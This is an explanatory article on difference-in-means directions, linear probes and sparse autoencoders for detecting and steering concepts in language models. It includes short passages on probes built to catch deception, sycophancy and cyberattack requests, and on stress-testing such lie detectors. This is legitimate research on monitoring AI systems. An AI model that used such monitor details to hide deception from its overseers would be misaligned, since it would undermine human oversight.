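# Difference-in-means and linear probes as baselines for concept detection and steering

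## Activations, concept directions and sparse autoencoders

Difference-in-means and linear probing are two simple methods for finding a concept inside a neural network. Both compare the numbers the network computes for examples that contain the concept with those it computes for examples that don't. Each method returns a direction, which is a list of numbers that points from "concept absent" towards "concept present". With language models, researchers use it to detect the concept in a text or to steer the model towards writing about it.

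Researchers began to apply sparse autoencoders to language models around 2023. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled text, and people work out afterwards what the directions stand for. It takes far more compute to train than a linear probe or a difference-in-means direction. Much of the argument over these methods is about whether, for a concept that someone can already name, a sparse autoencoder does any better than one direction from a small set of examples.

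### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. For each token, the model holds a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This vector is called the residual stream. Teaching notes from the Bau Lab trace the idea to Anthropic's paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

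An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small models, whose activations have 512 or 1,024 numbers. Activations in larger models have several thousand.

In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation for "bar" is the same in both sentences, at every layer, because the words that settle its meaning come later. A concept can therefore appear in the activations of some tokens in a text and not others, and a method that classifies whole texts has to combine the scores of many tokens.

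### Detection and steering

Detecting a concept such as baseball means deciding from the activations whether it is present in a text. Given a direction $w$ and an activation $h$, the usual score is the dot product $h \cdot w$, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of detection and steering methods, uses the highest token score as the score of the whole text.

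Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, so that its output expresses a concept more or less. The simplest way is to replace each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the concept direction and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If the concept is baseball and someone asks the steered model how to pack a suitcase, the answer should mention baseball and still give packing advice.

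A direction that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. Detection shows that the activations contain information about baseball, but not that the model uses that information to produce its output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

Researchers often grade detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a baseball detector gives three texts about baseball scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, a weather report 0.2, and a recipe that calls for a pitcher of water 0.5. The baseball text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a baseball text and another text, all except the pair with scores of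 0.4 and 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it can compare methods whose scores are on different scales, but it doesn't determine which threshold to use in practice.

### Why a concept might be a direction

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis the form most people now cite. If baseball has direction $w_1$ and Spanish has direction $w_2$, then the activation for a Spanish text about baseball contains the sum $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how strongly each concept is present. Working out from raw text that the subject is baseball may take a complicated computation, but only the last step, from the concept to the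 activation, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to tend to represent concepts this way because most of a network's arithmetic is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a concept in a single step.

The evidence supports the claim that some concepts are directions, but counts against the claim that all of them are. Lee and colleagues list sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude and longitude of places among the concepts that researchers have found to be linear in particular models. But days of the week and months lie on circles, and numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. A linear probe's accuracy can also depend on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy for "black stone or white stone", but 99% for "my stone or your stone".

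Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want each claim to name one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. This demand is reasonable and also useful in practice, because a direction that works for baseball in one model is little evidence about another concept or model.

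A second difficulty is that a space with 1,024 dimensions holds at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent these concepts with directions that overlap slightly. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the growth is still exponential when a linear readout must be able to recover each concept.

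When concept directions overlap, the readout for one concept picks up traces of others, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, with strength $t$, the three readouts are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths, $t$, 0 and 0. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, the three vectors cancel, and the activation is identical to that of a text with none of them.

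Superposition therefore helps only when concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network with five concepts to store in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

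In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, two independent and equally common concepts share one dimension, as $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each contributes half the variance of $h$, so the best linear readout explains half the variance of either concept, however rare the two become. A readout that can also set negative values to zero approaches perfect recovery as the concepts become rare. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

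### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model holds more concepts than dimensions, older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot list them all, because they return at most one direction per dimension. A sparse autoencoder has no such limit. It is a small separate network that takes an activation $x$, describes it with a long list of numbers $z$, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

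$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, and there are more latents than there are numbers in $x$, sometimes millions. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

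The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets its weight. Every active latent adds to the loss, so training favours descriptions that use only a few latents.

Each latent has two directions. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the reading direction, which determines when the latent is active, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the writing direction, which a researcher can add to activations to steer the model. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be equal. The sparse autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, learn them separately. They also have a separate threshold for each latent, and their training penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values.

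A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations is never exact, and the error can matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on GPT-4 that used a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

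### Labels after training, or before

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder doesn't refer to particular concepts, such as baseball, so its latents have to be labelled separately. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as "a set of linear probes without known labels". Cunningham and colleagues labelled latents with an automatic procedure that others had devised for neurons. They gave a language model passages on which a latent was active and prompted it to describe what the passages had in common. The language model then predicted, from the description alone, how active the latent would be on other passages. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

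The first five latents from one layer give a fair idea of the results. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and one about the number 5 scored 0.57. Last names scored 0.33 and legal terms 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that label was misleading. On average, the latents scored higher than single coordinates of the activation, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last.

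Jørgensen and Hansen instead use human labels, the tags (such as "baseball") that Stack Exchange users give their own posts. For each latent, the researchers compute the share of a post's tokens on which the latent is active, then look for the tag whose posts this share best identifies.

Good labels and high interpretability scores are, by themselves, weak evidence that training a sparse autoencoder found the model's own concepts. Shi and colleagues report a control experiment by Korznikov and others, who trained sparse autoencoders while holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The control was not entirely random, since the other weights still learned, and on at least one test of causal control, a frozen decoder did much worse than a trained one.

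A sparse autoencoder is not guaranteed to have a latent for the concept someone wants. Sharkey and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have them.

With difference-in-means and linear probes, the researcher first chooses a concept, such as baseball, then gathers texts with and without it. The researcher computes a direction from the two sets by subtracting their average activations or by training a classifier to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half of them positive, and had a language model write the positive ones. Language models can also help with sparse autoencoders, by describing the latents after training. Although the researcher chooses the direction's label, the direction can also reflect any other difference between the two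 sets of texts.

### Concept directions before sparse autoencoders

The simple methods are older than today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found a gender direction in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and kept the main direction that the ten differences shared. Even the single difference between "she" and "he" ranked occupations in rough agreement with what American crowdworkers considered stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.51). They also removed the gender component from the vectors of words such as "nurse" that ought to be neutral. Later work uses directions in the same two ways, to detect a concept and to edit it.

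In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take measurements at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block, with almost no increases along the way. But a probe can also do well on structure that the network never learned. In a small network for handwritten digits, random layers cut the error from 8% to 2% before any training.

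In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user choose the concept. To define "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things (30 images from a search engine were enough in some experiments) and trains a linear classifier to separate them from random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector". Kim and colleagues then measured the share of zebra pictures for which a small nudge along that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Since random pictures also yield a vector, they repeated the procedure with fresh random sets, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts whose results were not consistently different from chance.

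### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simple method that needs little compute and that researchers run on the same data and test as the method they care about. Without one, a score is hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues give an example from a model trained on chess transcripts, where the true state of the board is known. The best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents track properties of the board. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model scored 0.11, so the 0.48 reflects something the model had learned. Linear probes on the trained model's activations scored 0.98, so the single latents missed much of the board information in those activations.

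Comparing a sparse autoencoder with a simple baseline matters more as the autoencoder takes more compute to train. If subtracting two averages over 144 texts detects baseball as well as a latent does, then training the sparse autoencoder contributed nothing to that task. Unlike the baseline, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without labelled examples, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for and so has no examples to average. This advantage is smaller for a named concept, because anyone who wants to rely on a baseball latent needs labelled texts to check that it responds to baseball, and those texts are enough to compute a direction.

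## How a difference-in-means direction is computed

A researcher computes a difference-in-means direction by running the model once on each labelled text, averaging the activations for each class, and subtracting one average from the other. The method needs no training loop and very little tuning. What the direction represents depends on the texts and on the layer and tokens the researcher takes the activations from.

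### Choosing the examples

Subtracting the means keeps every average difference between the two sets of texts, so the sets should differ only in the concept. If the baseball texts are news reports and the others are recipes, the direction will point from recipes towards news reports as much as towards baseball.

Matching the positive and negative sets takes some care. In the training data of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones in answer to separately drawn instructions. The difference between the averages therefore includes any difference in style between the two models, and collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model answer each of 72 instructions twice, once bringing in the concept and once avoiding it.

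The format of the prompts seems to matter less. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tried seven prompt formats for each of 36 behaviours, such as adding an explicit instruction or putting five worked examples before the question. The formats gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, but these steered the model about equally well.

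### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Each layer has its own difference-in-means direction. One run of the model yields the activations at every layer, so a researcher can compute all the directions at once and keep the one that works best on held-out texts. Researchers usually choose a layer in the middle or second half of the model. The exact layer may not matter much for detection, since the average AUROC of Wu and colleagues' directions was between 0.921 and 0.955 across two layers in each of two models.

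One option is to average the activations over all tokens, as Wu and colleagues did. But tokens before the first hint of baseball have activations that cannot represent baseball, and these dilute the average. If only a third of the tokens in the positive texts carry the concept, the difference between the averages is a third as long as it would be if all of them did. It still points the same way, but the random error is three times as large relative to it, so matching the original accuracy takes nine times as many examples. Averaging over all tokens also gives a 300-token text three times the weight of a 100-token text, unless the researcher first averages within each text.

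The other option is to read a single token near the end, when the model has processed the whole text. Braun appended an answer such as "Yes" or "A" to each question and read the activation at that answer. This avoids the dilution, but the choice of answer token matters. If "A" always matched the behaviour, the direction would partly represent the letter A.

### Averaging, subtracting and scoring

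Write $h_i^+$ for the activations from the $n_+$ positive examples and $h_j^-$ for those from the $n_-$ negative ones. The two averages and the difference-in-means direction are

$$m_+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^+, \qquad m_- = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^-, \qquad w = m_+ - m_-$$

Researchers often divide $w$ by its length to get a direction $u = w/\lVert w \rVert$ of length 1. This multiplies every score by the same constant, so the AUROC doesn't change. It matters more for steering, because the steering strength then equals the distance by which the activation moves. (There is also a theoretical case for steering along $u$: EleutherAI, a research group, proved that it has the best worst-case effect when nobody knows which direction the model itself uses.)

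A researcher can turn the score $h \cdot u$ of a new activation $h$ into a yes-or-no decision by comparing it with a threshold halfway between the projections of the two averages, $\tfrac{1}{2}(m_+ + m_-)\cdot u$.

As an example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each. Two baseball texts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two other texts have (1, 1) and (1, 3).

- The positive average is (4, 2) and the negative average is (1, 2).
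- Their difference is (3, 0), which has length 3, so the unit direction is (1, 0).
- Along this direction, the averages project to 4 and 1, and the threshold is 2.5.

A new text with activation (2, 9) scores 2, so the detector classifies it as not about baseball. Its second number is far larger than any in the training texts, but it doesn't affect the score because the two classes have the same average there, which makes the direction's second component zero.

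Braun uses a convenient rescaling of this score, on which the negative average sits at −1, the midpoint at 0 and the positive average at 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,(h - m)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_+ + m_-)$$

In the example, the baseball text at (3, 1) gets $\kappa = 1/3$, so it is on the correct side but closer to the midpoint than to the average baseball text.

The midpoint is a good threshold if the scores of both classes are equally spread out and both classes are equally common. If only one text in a hundred is about baseball, even a small false positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives, so the threshold should be higher. The threshold also needs adjusting when a text's score is its highest token score, because the highest of several hundred token scores is usually well above their average, even in a text that has nothing to do with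 baseball. In that case, the researcher should compute the highest score in each training text, average these scores within each class, and put the threshold between the two averages.

### How many examples it takes

A finite sample gives only an estimate of the direction. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the averages over all possible texts of each kind, and let $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ be the true difference. The error of the estimate is

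$$w - \delta = (m_+ - \mu_+) - (m_- - \mu_-)$$

Both brackets are zero on average. If the examples are independent, the product of the brackets also averages to zero, so the expected squared length of the error is the sum of the expected squared lengths of the brackets. In each coordinate, the variance of an average of $n$ independent examples is the variance of one example divided by $n$. Adding up the coordinates gives

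$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w - \delta \rVert^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{n_+} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{n_-}$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here is the total variance over all coordinates.

In the worked example, the sample variances are 2 and 2 for the baseball texts, and 0 and 2 for the other texts. The estimated squared error of $w$ is 4/2 + 2/2 = 3, a third of its squared length of 9, so four examples are evidently too few to trust the direction.

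The formula also shows why a few dozen examples might be enough. Suppose the total variance within each class is ten times the squared length of $\delta$. With 36 examples per class, the expected squared error is 20/36, or 0.56, of the squared length of $\delta$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to $\delta$, so the cosine between $w$ and $\delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{1.56}$, or 0.80. With 72 examples per class, it rises to about 0.88.

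A cosine of 0.80 between the estimated and true directions may be good enough for detection. If the activations have 2,000 coordinates and vary equally in all directions, the averages of the two classes are 14 standard deviations apart along the true direction and 11 along the estimated one. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so real classes overlap more than this.

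Braun measured how quickly the direction stabilises as pairs are added, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs of positive and negative examples, then compared it with directions computed from random subsets of those pairs. In most of the 36 datasets, the cosine with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly too high as estimates of accuracy because the subsets and the reference share pairs. By the error formula, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the direction that unlimited data would give. In *VSPO* (2026), which uses a steering vector during further training of a model, the quality of the vector also rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off.

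Whether a smaller sample is enough can depend on the model. Yang and colleagues computed directions for 50 concepts from only 24 labelled examples each. Steering with these directions raised an overall score, measured on a scale of 0 to 2, by 0.209 on Gemma-2-9B but only 0.027 on Gemma-2-2B. Control directions computed from randomly assigned labels produced almost no gain on either model. With all 144 examples, in a slightly different test, the gains were 0.346 and 0.219, so the smaller model lost nearly all of the benefit when the sample shrank.

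Part of that loss may come from the steering strength, which Yang and colleagues chose with the full data and then kept fixed. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors from small samples worked best at lower strengths than vectors from large ones. It also reports that the raw difference between the averages shrinks as the sample grows, even though steering improves. This follows from the error formula, since the expected squared length of $w$ is the squared length of $\delta$ plus the expected squared error. Noise therefore accounts for part of the length of a long difference vector from a small sample. In the worked example, the best guess for the squared length of $\delta$ is 9 − 3 = 6.

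All of this counts independent examples, and the tokens of one passage are not independent. They share a subject, an author and a style. If any two tokens in a passage have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ passages of $k$ tokens each are worth only

$$\frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With 72 passages of 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.2, the 7,200 tokens are worth about 346. Making the passages longer hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 72/0.2 = 360. Writing another 72 passages would double it.

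### One contrast pair or many

Several named methods are versions of the same subtraction. The simplest is Activation Addition, which Turner and others proposed in 2023. It takes a contrast pair, one prompt with the concept and one without, and subtracts their activations at one layer (Akar, 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*). With one example per class, nothing averages out, so the result contains every difference between the two prompts. For a dataset that reaches a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs in Braun's experiment, the error formula gives a cosine of about 0.18 for a typical single pair. A carefully chosen pair of short prompts could do better, but the researcher would need other data to check.

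Contrastive Activation Addition, by Rimsky and others, uses many matched pairs. It subtracts the activations within each pair and averages the results. This sounds different from subtracting two averages, but for $n$ pairs the two are identical:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^- = m_+ - m_-$$

How the positive and negative examples are paired does not affect the mean difference. In the worked example, pairing (3, 1) with (1, 1) and (5, 3) with (1, 3) gives the differences (2, 0) and (4, 0), which average to (3, 0). Swapping the partners gives (2, −2) and (4, 2), which also average to (3, 0).

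Writing the examples in pairs is still worthwhile, because it changes the data. If both members of a pair answer the same question, whatever the question contributes to the activations cancels. The expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_+) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_-) - 2\operatorname{tr}(C)}{n}$$

where $C$ is the covariance between the two members of a pair. In the worked example, if the pairs with differences (2, 0) and (4, 0) really share a question, the estimated squared error drops from 3 to 1. When the two classes vary equally and the correlation within pairs is 0.8, matched pairs are as accurate as five times as many unmatched examples.

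Pairs can also show when one direction is a poor summary of the concept. Braun computed the cosine between each pair's difference and the overall direction. In the datasets where steering worked best, most of the differences pointed in roughly the overall direction. Where it worked worst, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the overall direction. Across the 36 datasets, those with a higher average cosine tended to have larger steering effects and fewer examples on which steering backfired. The individual differences are worth keeping because this information can't be recovered from the two means alone.

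### The leading principal component of differences

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and others introduced in 2023, also starts from differences between activations, but it takes their leading principal component, the direction along which they vary most, instead of their average. According to Akar, their version uses contrast pairs that differ only in the target concept and uses activations from the last token. Wu and colleagues tested a looser version. They mixed the positive and negative activations, split them into random pairs, scaled each difference to length 1 and took the leading component. In about half of those pairs, both members belong to the same class, so their difference contains no information about the label.

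If we ignore the scaling, the covariance of differences between random pairs is twice the covariance of the whole set. So the method finds the direction in which the whole set varies most, which is the concept direction only if the concept causes more variation than anything else. The method almost works in the worked example, where the leading component is 15 degrees from (1, 0). If we double the second number in all four activations, the difference in means is still (3, 0), but the leading component is now 61 degrees from (1, 0), mostly along the coordinate that is irrelevant to baseball.

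The detection results are consistent with this. On Wu and colleagues' data, difference-in-means had an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.712 for LAT and 0.652 for the leading component of the positive examples alone. Properly matched pairs should help LAT, because subtracting within a pair removes much of the irrelevant variation, so the 0.712 doesn't show how well the original recipe works. In Yang and colleagues' steering test with 24 examples, LAT gained 0.040 on the larger model and 0.004 on the smaller one, well below difference-in-means on both.

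The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher needs labels to tell which end means "concept present". Standard PCA software also subtracts the average difference before it looks for the leading component. If every difference runs from negative to positive, that average is the difference-in-means direction, so subtracting it removes the direction the researcher wants. Random pairing avoids this, as does flipping the order in half of the pairs.

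### Splitting a direction into narrower ones

A broad contrast between positive and negative examples gives a direction that covers more than one concept. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector using questions and answers about biomedical research as the positives and general instructions and answers as the negatives. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B with it, immune signalling stood out in some answers, and scientific studies or disease stood out in others.

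To separate these narrower concepts, they matched each token activation from the biomedical data with the most similar one from the general data in the same batch and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 latents on these differences. Each latent's writing direction is a candidate for a narrower concept. Language models described how each candidate changed the output and removed candidates that were irrelevant, ineffective or duplicates. Two to four directions remained for each model and layer, such as one for cell signalling and one for medical treatment.

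Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent each direction's effect was. They steered answers to 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent concept that steering had added to each answer, and computed the average similarity between the names. On the biomedical data, the plain vector scored between 0.14 and 0.21 across two models and two layers, while the narrower directions averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. On a second dataset, which contrasts unsafe with safe responses, the narrower directions scored higher in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the plain vector scored 0.50 and the narrower directions 0.44, because the plain vector was already narrow and mostly steered answers toward cyberattacks.

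The sparse autoencoder may account for little of the gain. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen individual differences produced part of it. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique close to principal component analysis, produced directions that were about as consistent as the autoencoder's and scored higher in five of the eight settings. The sparse autoencoder's advantage was that adding latents gave finer concepts, while adding singular vectors did not.

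The method started from 8,192 prompt-response pairs per dataset, far more than the plain method needs. A direction that covers only medical treatment is bound to vary less, so greater consistency doesn't mean better steering towards biomedicine. Splitting a vector is most useful when the researcher doesn't know what is in it.

### Vectors recovered from optimised inputs

Akar computed a plain difference-in-means vector for answering in German, using German questions and answers paired with their English counterparts. When Akar added this vector to Gemma-2-2B's activations at four layers, at the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the answer, the model answered 90% of 30 English prompts in German.

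A search algorithm then looked for a 20-token suffix for each prompt. It swapped one token at a time, over 250 steps, to bring the activations at the formatting tokens as close as possible to those the vector would have caused. With the resulting suffixes, which were mostly unreadable, the model answered in German 87% of the time.

Akar converted the suffixes back to vectors by subtracting the activations without each suffix from those with it. The average of these differences over all 30 prompts produced German answers 80% of the time, on three fewer prompts than the plain vector. Vectors recovered from a single prompt's suffix did so only 63% of the time, as expected without averaging to reduce the noise. The optimisation therefore did not improve on the subtraction it started from, but it did produce a suffix that works on a model whose activations the user cannot edit.

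## How a linear probe is trained, and what it may learn by mistake

A linear probe scores an activation with a dot product, just as a difference-in-means direction does. A training algorithm adjusts the probe's direction until the scores separate the labelled examples as well as possible, rather than computing it by subtracting two averages. This often improves detection, but the probe will also use anything in the training data that predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

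### The loss and the penalty

Suppose example $i$ has activation $h_i$ and label $y_i$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

and looks for the direction $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

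The first term is the cross-entropy, which is largest for confident mistakes. If a text is about baseball, it adds 0.11 to the sum when the probe gives "baseball" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1.

Ignoring the penalty, each training step moves $w$ along $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i$. If $w$ and $b$ start at zero, every probability is 1/2, and with equally many examples in each class this sum equals $\tfrac{1}{4}(m_+ - m_-)$, so the first step is exactly in the difference-in-means direction. Later steps differ because an example that the probe classifies correctly and confidently has $y_i - p_i$ close to zero and contributes little. The final direction depends mostly on the examples that are hard to tell apart and, as the next section explains, on how activations vary within each class.

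Without the second term, training may never converge. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, doubling it makes every probability more confident and lowers the loss again. Such a $w$ is easy to find because a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, except in special arrangements such as three points on a line. With 4,096 numbers per activation and a few hundred texts, a probe can fit even random labels.

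The L2 penalty, $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$, keeps all the weights small. A very strong one keeps every probability near 1/2, so with balanced classes the probe's direction approaches the difference-in-means direction. An L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_k |w_k|$, sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits inputs that are individually meaningful, which single coordinates of an activation usually aren't. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) accordingly used L2 for probes on raw activations and L1 for probes on sparse autoencoder latents. They tried ten settings of each method and kept the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, labelled examples held out from training.

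Researchers choose the layer in the same way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the examples and testing on the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn. Both members of a matched pair stayed in the same fifth, so the probe was never trained on one and tested on the other. The best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for high-stakes situations.

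Validation data is only useful for choosing between probes if their scores on it differ. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) describe a worse case in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where they rebuilt an earlier deception probe on an 80-layer model. Layer 4 was the earliest layer with the highest validation score, presumably because the training examples were so easy to separate. When they chose again using a different dataset, of role-played deception, they got layer 22.

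### From token scores to one score per text

A probe gives every token a score, so the researcher needs a pooling rule that reduces the scores to one. The simplest rules take the last token's score, the mean or the maximum. For a linear probe, the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean activation.

An attention-pooled probe learns which tokens to count. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the activations of a text's tokens. The probe has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$, and its score is

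$$\operatorname{softmax}(X q)\cdot (X v) = \frac{\sum_t e^{x_t \cdot q}\,(x_t \cdot v)}{\sum_t e^{x_t \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t \cdot v$ is the ordinary score of token $t$, and $x_t \cdot q$ determines its weight. If $q$ is zero, all tokens get the same weight and the rule reduces to the mean. If $q$ is very long, almost all the weight goes to one token.

For example, a baseball probe with a threshold of 0 might score the nine words of "The pitcher struck out nine, then everyone went home" as −2, 1, 2, 4, 1, −2, −3, −3 and −1. If $x_t \cdot q$ in the attention-pooled probe is 3 for "out" and 0 for the other words, "out" gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+8)$, or 0.72. The words of "The pitcher was full of water" might score −2, 1, −1, −3, −3 and −4, with equal weights. The first two words score the same in both sentences because their activations don't depend on later words.

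| Sentence | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher struck out nine… | −1 (no) | −0.3 (no) | 4 (yes) | 2.6 (yes) |
| The pitcher was full of water | −4 (no) | −2 (no) | 1 (yes) | −2 (no) |

The last token and the mean miss the baseball sentence, and the maximum wrongly flags the water sentence. Attention pooling gets both right here, but so would the maximum with a threshold of 2. Attention weights also get smaller in long texts. If "out" were one word among 1,000, with the same $x_t \cdot q$, its weight would fall from 0.72 to 0.02.

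The best rule depends on where in the text the evidence is. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that attention pooling and the mean did well and the last token did badly, as expected when the stakes depend on the whole conversation. The mean worked best when training data were scarce, since it has no $q$ to learn. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, by contrast, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last word or so. There, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on a new topic, and mean pooling did worst.

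In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their attention-pooled probes, trained on short prompts, raised too many false alarms on long ones. They replaced the weighted average with a maximum for each of several learned vectors $v$, then summed the maxima. This also keeps the signal from a short harmful passage from being averaged away in a long document.

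### What a high score proves

A probe that does well on its training data may have learned the concept itself, a correlation that holds only in that data, or noise, meaning chance patterns in the particular examples. Fitting to noise is easy to detect because the probe's score drops on new examples of the same kind.

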